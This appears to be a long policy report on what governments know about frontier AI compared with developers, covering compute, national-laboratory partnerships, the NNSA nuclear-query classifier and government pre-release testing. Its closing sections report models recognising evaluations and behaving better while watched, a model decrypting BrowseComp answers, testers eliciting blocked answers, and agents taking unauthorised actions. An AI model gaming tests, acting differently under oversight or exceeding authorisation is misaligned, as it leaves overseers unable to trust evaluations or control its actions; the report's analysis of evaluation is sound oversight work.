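Anthropic has not disclosed its computing capacity. The main evidence is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which suggests that its capacity was smaller than OpenAI claimed. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, but the estimate still relies partly on a competitor's claim.

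A chip count also does not show how the chips are being used. The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its computers between its AI laboratory, cloud customers and advertising business. A government would learn little from a satellite picture of a data center about whether a company had started an unusually large training run there.

### Training data and weights

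No single company owns the raw material for training. Developers collect text from the public web, much of it under other people's copyright, and add material that they license, pay people to write, take from their users or generate with earlier models. The finished collection is private because the developer chose what to include and in what proportions. Access to new sources is also becoming more exclusive. Stanford HAI cites the *New York Times*'s May 2025 licence to Amazon and similar talks between Meta and news organisations, and links the deals to the shrinking supply of openly available data.

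Outsiders know little about the know-how, compute and data that AI companies hold. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information that a developer might make public, such as the five largest sources of licensed data, the amount of compute in the final training run and the number of users. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release.

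The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies, including Chinese ones. But part of the fall came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that scores well overall, published the compute, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 and withheld all three in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Amazon's by 2.

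IBM scored 95 on the index, so a company can disclose far more than most do. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and is not competing to build the most capable model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. The index measures only what companies publish, so a government with a confidential agreement may know more than the scores imply.

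Secrecy about data also makes models harder to test. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and a high score then shows little about its ability. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A public evaluator can write new questions and keep them secret, but this takes time and money that access to the company's records would save.

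The weights belong to the developer, which usually keeps them on computers it controls. In 2025, the most common form of release, used for 45 of the 95 notable models, was an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to the model and receive its answers without holding the weights. Anyone who pays can therefore study how a model released this way behaves, within the limits the company sets, but cannot look inside it or remove its safeguards to see what it could do without them.

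OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many weights, or parameters, their leading models have, how much data they used or how long training took. The largest reported models have stayed near one trillion parameters for three years, but Stanford HAI warns that this probably reflects missing reports more than an end to growth. Training compute is easier to estimate, from the hardware or, if that is unknown, from how well the model performs.

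### Methods and people

Universities teach the general principles of building a language model, but most of the details that distinguish a frontier model from an ordinary one are not public. Developers released open-source training code for only 4 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and kept the code for 80 private.

Companies also seem to publish less of their most influential research. Industry alone accounted for 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only 6 of the 100 from 2024. The trend is less certain than these figures suggest, because citations take years to accumulate and papers that companies write jointly with universities are counted separately. Even so, industry's share of the most-cited papers is far smaller than its near-total share of notable models, and universities write most AI papers.

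Published papers also leave out much of what a company learned. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. Many of those experiments presumably failed, and a developer that knows which ones failed can avoid paying to run them again. A public laboratory starting from the published literature would have to repeat some of that work at its own expense.

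Much of this knowledge is in people's heads. Stanford HAI counts about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, more than four times as many as in second-placed India. The count is a poor measure of how many people could train a frontier model, because it relies on visible output such as papers and published models and may miss a company engineer whose whole career has been confidential work. The people with experience of training frontier models work mainly for a handful of companies, at salaries above what government pay scales allow.

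Unlike nuclear weapons designers, however, AI researchers can take their skills to another employer. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French developer Mistral in 2023. California, where many of the developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Departing employees are not allowed to take documents or code, but they keep their judgement about what is worth trying. Companies therefore find it harder to keep know-how from one another than from the state, which usually offers lower pay.

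### Records of use and work inside the companies

Developers learn a great deal from their users. OpenAI serves around one billion people, and its records show what they ask for, where the model fails and how some try to misuse it. A government may hold surveys, complaints and police reports, but it has no comparable information about the millions of conversations that take place each day. Privacy law gives companies a good reason not to publish the conversations themselves, but it does not explain why they publish so few statistics about them.

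Their own use of AI is even harder to observe. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company had estimated that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code its engineers added to their software in May. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

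These claims could matter more to a government than almost any published test result, because a company whose models speed up its own research might improve faster than officials expect. But outsiders cannot verify them. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and an auditor would need internal project records to repeat the rating. The measures are also hard to interpret, because a model could write four fifths of the code while people still made nearly all the important decisions. Both companies have reasons to impress investors with such figures, and may have reasons to understate them to regulators.

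### Limits of the private monopoly

The nuclear state was a single owner with no lawful competitors, whereas frontier AI has several owners, some of which give away part of their work as open-weight models. Anyone may download the weights of these models, so a public laboratory can run them on its own computers, examine their internal workings and change them without asking permission.

Open-weight models trail the best private ones, but by less than a generation. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points in late September 2026. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other open-weight models it compared. A gap in points does not translate directly into time, but an earlier case suggests how long the delay might be. OpenAI introduced its first model trained to reason at length before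 answering in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model and described its training.

Releasing a model's weights does not make the rest of its development public. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30 on the Transparency Index, below the average for all companies. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, also publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models. Stanford HAI describes Olmo 3.1 as comparable on several tests with xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters, but its chart for the mathematics competition it gives as an example shows Olmo 3 at 78 per cent and Grok 4 at 93. The institute's work shows that an organisation outside the large companies can build and fully document a respectable model, though not one at the frontier.

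The market for compute is also open. Epoch AI finds that the top developers are not using much of the world's AI compute, although their share may grow considerably within a few years. SpaceXAI rents some of its capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google, and a government could rent compute too. Renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for universities, but a rich state could afford it if it had the political will to spend the money.

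Competition also produces information. OpenAI wrote a memo about Anthropic's capacity, for example, and rivals quickly test each new release. The rivalry between Livermore and Los Alamos had a similar effect, but the US government owned both laboratories and could order each to review the other's work. AI companies disclose one another's weaknesses when it suits them, and they share an interest in keeping training data and internal results confidential.

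### What the state still knows better

But governments know more than AI companies where AI touches on weapons and espionage. The law still treats nuclear weapons designs as Restricted Data, so an AI company cannot keep a library of them to check its model's answers against. If a model produced a plausible description of a bomb component, most of the company's staff could not tell whether the component would work, and the few who could would have learned how in government service. Livermore and Los Alamos employ people who can tell. Governments' classified work on biological and chemical weapons also helps them distinguish dangerous answers from ones that only sound dangerous.

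Intelligence agencies also have a wider view of threats. When a company sees an attack on its own network, an agency may know which group is behind it, what else that group has stolen and which government pays it. Agencies can gather information about foreign AI programmes that no American company could lawfully obtain.

This knowledge gives a government something to offer. A developer needs the state's experts to find out whether its model could help build a weapon, and those experts need access to the model to do the work. The knowledge is little help on subjects where the government has no secrets, such as whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. The company usually has the best evidence on those subjects.

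### Which gaps are likely to last

A government could close the gap in compute figures fairly cheaply. It can already count buildings and power lines. Pilz and colleagues suggest also requiring companies to report the performance of their largest machines and the total size of their infrastructure. False reports would be risky because they could be checked against chip sales, electricity bills and financial accounts. Any competent laboratory can also learn about released models, and published research and open-weight models keep general technical understanding from falling far behind. The shortage of experienced staff is more serious, but better pay and exchanges with industry could reduce it.

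The gap in officials' knowledge of unreleased models is more persistent. It closes for each model when the company releases it, but by then the company is usually working on the next one. Officials who can study only released models are therefore usually a generation behind, and the delay matters most when capabilities are improving quickly.

A company's training records may stay private permanently. An outsider could not use the finished weights or a long series of tests to reconstruct which data the company used, which experiments it abandoned or what warning signs its engineers noticed. Internal use may stay private too. A company can run thousands of copies of a model on its own research without selling anything, and the only evidence outside its own systems would be a larger electricity bill.

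The government also had to trust its weapons designers, but it owned the test records on which they based their opinions. It depends on frontier AI developers for both the opinions and the records.

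## The nuclear laboratories as users of private AI models

The laboratories that design American nuclear weapons now depend on private AI developers too. They have their own scientific data, supercomputers and weapons experts, but the most capable AI models they use come from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The main programme is the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order, *LAUNCHING THE GENESIS MISSION* (White House, 2025). He called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and told the Energy Secretary to build a platform that combines the laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, AI models, datasets and automated laboratories. Under the plan, the state would also train its own scientific models on federal data, which Trump described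 as the world's largest collection of scientific datasets.

For technology that the state lacks, the Energy Secretary has to find "external partners possessing advanced AI, data, or computing capabilities". The order gives him no power to demand a model from a company, so he has to reach an agreement. General Groves, by contrast, could tell Szilard to sign over his patents or leave.

### Agreements, pledges and awards

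In December 2025 the department announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Such memorandums usually state the parties' intentions without binding them. According to EnergyNow (2025), OpenAI's memorandum covered the use of its models and tools in laboratory research, and Anthropic was to supply its Claude models and a dedicated engineering team. The engineers would help the laboratories develop AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Laboratory staff could learn from working with these engineers, though mostly about how to use Claude and not how to train a similar model.

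The Department of Energy seems to have wanted to avoid depending on one supplier. Its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* promised that products made for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably means they should work with more than one company's technology. Some of the supply comes through ordinary purchasing. Google Cloud offers the laboratories its Gemini models on the same standard terms and prices as every other federal agency.

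Companies also give resources away. In February 2026 the Department of Energy set up a consortium for its partners. By July it included all 17 of the department's national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic bodies. In July the department put the members' commitments at more than $800 million (Department of Energy, 2026). Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, the rival chip maker AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million.

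The $2.4 billion is almost six times the roughly $410 million in project awards that the department had announced by then. But the companies are giving mostly products, not cash, and a credit worth $1 million at list price may cost its issuer much less. The awards are also only part of the government's spending. In July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed contributions from more than 15 federal agencies, including grants, datasets and research facilities.

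The department made its first 278 awards in July, worth about $250 million in total and mostly to small teams. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* puts the number of applications at more than 5,000. Skinner (2026) reports that the department's own laboratories lead 87 of the projects. Large teams had to include a private partner to apply, and Wilkinson found that companies were the largest group of participants overall, ahead of universities and laboratories.

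Twelve larger awards followed in October, worth $159 million. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads a project to simulate its experimental fusion device, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads one on AI for designing and running particle accelerators. Most of the projects apply AI to some other science, so they can succeed without anyone learning how to build a frontier model.

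### The Model Access Gateway

Researchers reach the commercial models through the Model Access Gateway, part of the department's American Science Cloud. A member of an approved project creates an account, generates a digital key and picks a model. The gateway passes requests to the model and counts them against the project's allowance. The department promised "no waiting on procurement" in a video at its July summit, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*.

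The Department of Energy's *OPENCODE CLI* (2026), a set-up card from the same month, lists the models available to the coding program OpenCode. They include OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Amazon's Nova Pro 1, Mistral Large 3 from France and Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick. One key works for all of them, so a team can switch models by typing a different name. This gives the department some protection if a supplier raises its price or withdraws its service, as long as another company offers an equally good model.

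In October 2026, the gateway was still open only to approved teams from the first group of small awards, including any laboratory staff on those teams, according to American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*. Other laboratory staff have different routes to AI models. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, for example, runs models on its own computers and lets researchers at eight other laboratories use them. Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) describes how the service grew out of a design for running many AI tasks at once without a commercial cloud.

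The gateway gives the department usage records like those AI companies hold, but on a smaller scale. Its dashboard shows requests, models and how much of each allowance a project has used. Researchers also learn where a model fails in their field, which the developer may not know. Neither the records nor this experience shows what data the developer trained the model on or what its unreleased models can do.

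### Who owns the weights, the data and the results

The developers keep the weights of the closed models on the gateway. The laboratories can keep their own copy of the open-weight Llama.

It is less clear who will own the results. Trump told the Energy Secretary to "establish clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization" of what the mission produces, including inventions from experiments that an AI system directs. The Secretary also had to draw up standard agreements for sharing data and models. Trump's order set deadlines for most of the technical tasks but none for the policies or agreements.

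Neither the policies nor the text of any company's agreement appears to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer may use the laboratories' questions to improve its models, or who would own a new alloy designed with the help of a commercial model. The Secretary's first annual report on the mission, due by 24 November 2026, must cover the partnerships, but he is required only to send it to the President, not to publish it.

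American law suggests what such agreements could contain. The order mentions cooperative research and development agreements, the standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and a company. The partners can negotiate who owns an invention, but the government keeps at least a free licence to use what its laboratory's employees invent. Bush's wartime contracts for atomic work, by contrast, settled ownership in advance in the government's favour. Under the modern agreements, the partners can also keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years.

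Control over the data is clearer. Federal datasets stay subject to the government's rules on classification, privacy and intellectual property, and outside partners must meet its security standards to use them. But a company that trains a model on a dataset keeps some of the dataset's value in the weights, even after it returns or deletes the files. The unpublished agreements would have to settle whether companies may keep that value.

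### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025, before the Genesis Mission, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network that year and shares it with Livermore and Sandia. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado. The model's planned uses included research on how plutonium ages and on safeguards against biological threats.

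An OpenAI representative carried model weights to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to Keating's (2026) Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

Los Alamos therefore has a copy of a closed model on a government computer, which a gateway user lacks. Technically, its staff could study the model's internal workings or test it for months without the company watching. Whether they may do so depends on terms that neither side has published. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says the laboratories' nuclear security work will involve "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. The wording does not specify whether OpenAI can refuse a use.

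The arrangement also limits what OpenAI learns, because a classified network keeps the laboratories' questions out of its usual customer records. OpenAI staff other than its cleared researchers probably know little about how well o3 handles weapons research. The laboratories know how well it performs, and they can check its answers against test data that OpenAI has never seen.

But laboratory staff cannot use this knowledge to build a better model of the same kind. A weapons designer at Los Alamos who found a fault in a bomb could go back to the drawings and test records. With o3, the staff can report a fault, work around it or perhaps adjust their copy, but OpenAI holds the training data and the record of earlier experiments. When OpenAI trains a better model, the laboratory's copy becomes outdated, and the laboratory has to ask for a new one.

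### A filter for nuclear weapons questions

In the second case, the state had the dangerous knowledge and Anthropic had the model, Claude. The company wanted to stop people from using Claude to work on nuclear weapons, but it could not easily tell a dangerous conversation from a student's question about reactors. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes a company statement that the secrecy of weapons information makes the risk hard to assess "for a private company acting alone".

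The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year red-teaming Claude, or trying to draw harmful answers out of it. From this work it compiled a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations about nuclear matters as harmless or concerning.

The partners tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, so Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly. Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary testing. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) adds that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms.

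If these figures describe the same test, about three quarters of the prompts must have been weapons queries. The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a missed weapons query. Missing 5.2 per cent of the weapons queries gives an error rate of 4 per cent across all prompts only if they make up about that share of the set. A set of 300 prompts would then contain roughly 230 weapons queries, of which the classifier missed 12, and 70 harmless prompts.

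Seventy harmless prompts are too few to rule out false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 70 of them about one time in four. Nearly all conversations in real use are harmless, so at that rate a million conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms. Axios also reports that Anthropic used artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If any of the same prompts were used for both, the test would overstate the classifier's accuracy.

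Better evidence would come from real conversations, which only Anthropic has. By August 2025 the company was already running the classifier on them and wrote that early data suggested it worked well. The NNSA could judge the artificial prompts itself but had to rely on Anthropic to learn how the classifier performed after deployment.

The division of labour was still sensible. A list of warning signs helps a company recognise a dangerous conversation without teaching it how a weapon works, so the NNSA did not have to hand over its designs. Anthropic also kept its model and its users' conversations to itself. However, the exchange depended on Anthropic's willingness to take part. The company planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but other developers could choose whether to adopt it.

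### Genesis-Science-1

The Department of Energy is also trying to obtain a model that no supplier can withdraw. On 7 August 2026 it announced a programme of open-weight models for science (Department of Energy, 2026). It is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with the American company Arcee AI, whose largest existing open-weight model has 400 billion parameters.

The laboratories and other research bodies are to supply much of the scientific material used to train the model. The department asked for scientific text and computer code for the early stages of training, and for worked examples, realistic research tasks and scoring rules for the later ones. Contributors of early-stage material had one week to apply and two more to deliver. They could state how the programme may handle their material, and those selected would work with the researchers who build and evaluate the models. Darío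 Gil, the official who directs the Genesis Mission, described Genesis-Science-1 as "an open model trained on the real work of the national laboratories".

In September 2026 the model was still in development. The Department of Energy planned to release the weights, a technical report and demonstration material, but did not list training data or code. The model would therefore be less open than the Allen Institute's Olmo.

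Open weights would solve several of the problems at Los Alamos. A laboratory could install the model on a classified network without negotiating a delivery, and keep using it if Arcee closed or changed its policies. Open weights alone would not teach the laboratories how to train models. Arcee prepares data, designs models and trains them itself, and laboratory scientists would learn these steps by working on them with its engineers, but not by only sending data and grading answers. Nothing published so far suggests that the model will match the best private ones, and the department presents it as a shared base for scientific work.

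### Entanglement and the case for partnership

Sharing models and data creates security risks for both the laboratories and the AI companies. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, a commentary by Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines these risks. Classified weapons systems run on closed networks, but much of the related research does not. A spy who broke into a shared system to steal a company's model might also find information related to nuclear weapons.

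Wentz worries about misunderstandings as well as theft. American officials might mistake ordinary commercial espionage for an attempt to scout the nuclear arsenal and respond more harshly. That prospect could deter some thieves, but it also makes an intrusion more dangerous.

He also expects attackers to look for the least protected partner. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to reach sensitive data. The Model Access Gateway also issues keys, and the July awards alone involve 342 institutions. The department's set-up card tells users to keep keys out of shared project files, which every user has to remember to do. A thief could use a stolen key to run models at the project's expense, though it would not necessarily give access to laboratory data. Wentz recommends strict identity checks and keeping the most sensitive data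 inside the laboratories.

Wentz nevertheless supports the partnerships, partly because each side has something the other lacks. AI companies are running short of good training data, while the laboratories can produce new data by simulating nuclear reactions or the decay of materials. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) argued similarly when it announced the OpenAI agreement, saying that the laboratories complement industry because their research facilities generate data that exists nowhere else. Gil argues that partners add capacity and speed. That argument is persuasive for science, where a researcher who needs a good model this year gains little from waiting for a public one.

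The Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data* assigns the department's own researchers work that the market is unlikely to do to the standard science needs, including developing agents that do not depend on one vendor and evaluating models independently. The department also plans open tools to test whether models are robust, scientifically valid and safe. In October 2026, model evaluation was still a planned feature of the gateway. Until it is added, the gateway's users have to judge models mainly by how well the models perform in their own research.

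## Government test centres and the access that companies grant them

Two government bodies test frontier models as their main job. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both are public evaluators, which test AI models they did not build. Developers often let them test a model before its release (pre-deployment access), so their staff can learn about a new model earlier than most officials. But the company still owns the model and decides what the testers receive and for how long.

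### What a tester receives

A tester usually gets a key to the developer's query interface (API), sends tasks to the model and scores its answers. This is enough to measure many skills, but safeguards can hide others. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may lack the ability, or its developer may have trained it to decline. The tester needs a version with fewer safeguards to find out which. Developers can also grant deeper access.

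| What the company provides | What a tester can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Query interface | How the model behaves for customers | What it could do without safeguards |
| Version with fewer safeguards | Abilities that the safeguards conceal | How the model reaches its answers |
| The model's raw written reasoning | Signs that it planned to cheat or suspected a test | Anything it does not write down |
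| Documents and staff interviews | Training history, internal use, precautions | What the staff leave out or do not know |
| Weights | Internal workings, with no company watching the tests | Training data and abandoned experiments |

Some of the most detailed accounts of testing terms come from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and written answers to questions about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

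METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, using five tasks and API access over ten business days. Anthropic did not pay for the work. It could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. METR examined whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own research, and warned that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies.

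Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the company's internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. That can be true without contradicting METR, but a reader who saw only this statement could mistake the external testing, which lasted two weeks, for an audit.

Documents and interviews can cover matters that no test of the finished model could settle, such as how the company monitors it. For a review published in October 2025, METR received existing internal papers and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key Anthropic employees. Reviewers with this kind of access still depend on the company to choose relevant papers.

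Weights are the hardest thing for evaluators to obtain. A public evaluator can download those of an open-weight model, and Los Alamos has a copy of OpenAI's o3 for its research, but a company asked to hand over closed weights for testing has reason to worry about the tester's security. METR's *Updates*, the nonprofit's publication list, includes a notice that attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Stolen weights would have been much worse, because a company cannot cancel them as it can a key.

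### CAISI's five agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The agreements allowed the institute to test major models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute also authorised Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers, to run tests on its behalf. Developers who used that service could choose whether to share the results with governments.

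In November 2024 the institute published its first test, which it ran jointly with its British counterpart. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 90 per cent of the cyber tasks for non-experts and 36 per cent of those at apprentice level. The testers also got the model to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The results were public, so anyone could compare them with what Anthropic had written about the model.

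In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies with such agreements to five. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent institute, NIST, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where the government can use its own knowledge of weapons.

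The total is a poor measure of how thorough the work was, because one evaluation might take a few days and another several months. The companies' obligations are also vague. NIST writes of information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI can tell a developer about a fault but cannot order a repair. Meta, which also trains large models, was not among the five. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

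### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a second route to unreleased models on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several agencies sixty days to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage, decides which models cross it.

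Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is likely to qualify. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids. Both steps are voluntary. Trump added that this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other requirement to get permission before releasing a model.

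The maximum of thirty days would be longer than METR had with Opus 5.5, but a company could offer less. The process also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could fall below the threshold and still be dangerous in biology. The Commerce Department, whose staff have tested models since 2024, has only a consulting role.

Secrecy keeps the test questions out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises having the NSA director both set the standard and judge models against it. It proposes that federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the work. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final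 decisions.

This is a more modest use of the national laboratory model than the proposals for a new AI laboratory, and probably a more practical one. It would improve the evaluation of models that companies submit, but it would not make companies submit models they wanted to withhold. The Congressional Research Service sees the same gap in the scheme as a whole and adds that the review period may be too short to reveal some risks.

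The service also mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government can therefore give companies orders outside the voluntary scheme, and companies know it. Some may cooperate to stay on good terms with officials, while others may hesitate to show the government an alarming model early if they expect an order to withdraw it.

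### A small budget and no permanent leader

CAISI is poorly placed to make full use of its agreements. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) describes a division with $10 million a year and no permanent leader. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now filling in. Other staff have also left.

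CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it no longer published its safety reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's managers had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry, while others hope that closer ties to the President will bring more money.

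Officials may still be testing models and learning a great deal in private, even though publication has halted. Secrecy is sensible for a finding that would help an attacker. But without reports, outside researchers cannot correct CAISI's methods or tell whether a company ignored its advice. A developer could release a model despite a bad result, and its customers would not know about the result.

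### The British institute

By the Associated Press's comparison, UK AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. Its parent department, DSIT, says the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers.

The leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute have the kind of experience that governments usually struggle to recruit. According to the institute, its chief technology officer led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. Britain has therefore brought some of the companies' know-how into government, though a testing body needs far fewer people with this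 experience than a laboratory that trains frontier models.

The institute uses this expertise to produce its own findings. It tests models on cyber ranges, practice networks built for attack exercises, and has found that recent models can carry out long attacks there with little human help. In August 2026 it reported on AI agents that took actions nobody had authorised. For findings like these, officials do not have to rely on a developer's account of what its model does, but they still need the developer's permission to test the model before release.

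Good testing is expensive, however. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's advice to always interpret a cyber result in light of the compute the testers used. A model that fails a task on a small budget may complete it with more time and more attempts, so an underfunded agency may underestimate the model. An attacker with more money could then discover abilities that the government's test missed.

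UK AISI knows more than CAISI but has no more power to stop a release. The value of that knowledge depends on how reliable the tests are.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose that 10 per cent of new models are dangerous, and an official wants to know whether the latest one is. If its developer reports every model as safe, the official learns nothing from the report, and the chance that the model is dangerous stays at 10 per cent.

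Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a public evaluator has a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and clears 90 per cent of safe ones. Then 20 dangerous models and 810 safe ones pass. The chance that a model is dangerous falls from 10 per cent before the test to about 2.4 per cent (20 in 830) once it has passed.

A failed test is harder to act on. The evaluator would flag 80 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, so a company could correctly object that most flagged models are safe. The evaluator would need to examine the model more closely before recommending a delay, and would probably have to ask the company for more access to do so.

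If half of the dangerous models detect the test and behave well until it is over, the test catches only 40 per cent of dangerous models, and 60 of them pass along with the 810 safe ones. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous is then about 6.9 per cent. The official still knows more than the developer's report could show, but the test has lost more than half of its benefit.

Repeating the test would not solve this problem. If the original test missed dangerous models purely by chance, a second round would lower the figure from 2.4 to about 0.5 per cent. But a model that recognises the first round as a test will probably recognise the second. If half of the dangerous models recognised both, the second round would lower the figure only from 6.9 to about 6.7 per cent. A government that doubled its testing budget would gain very little unless it also found a different kind of evidence.

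### How often models recognise tests

Nobody knows how often models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic found signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had noticed the conversation was artificial in about 13 per cent of automated scenarios. LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* ("I think you're testing me"), a Greek news report, adds that models tend to follow their rules more strictly once they recognise a test.

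That 13 per cent cannot be used in the invented example because it is a share of scenarios for one model, not the share of dangerous models that a test misses. It could also be too low, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything that shows this. But a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would have otherwise.

A model that recognises a test can score higher as a result, as well as lower. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A high score gained this way shows ingenuity, but not the research skill the test was meant to measure.

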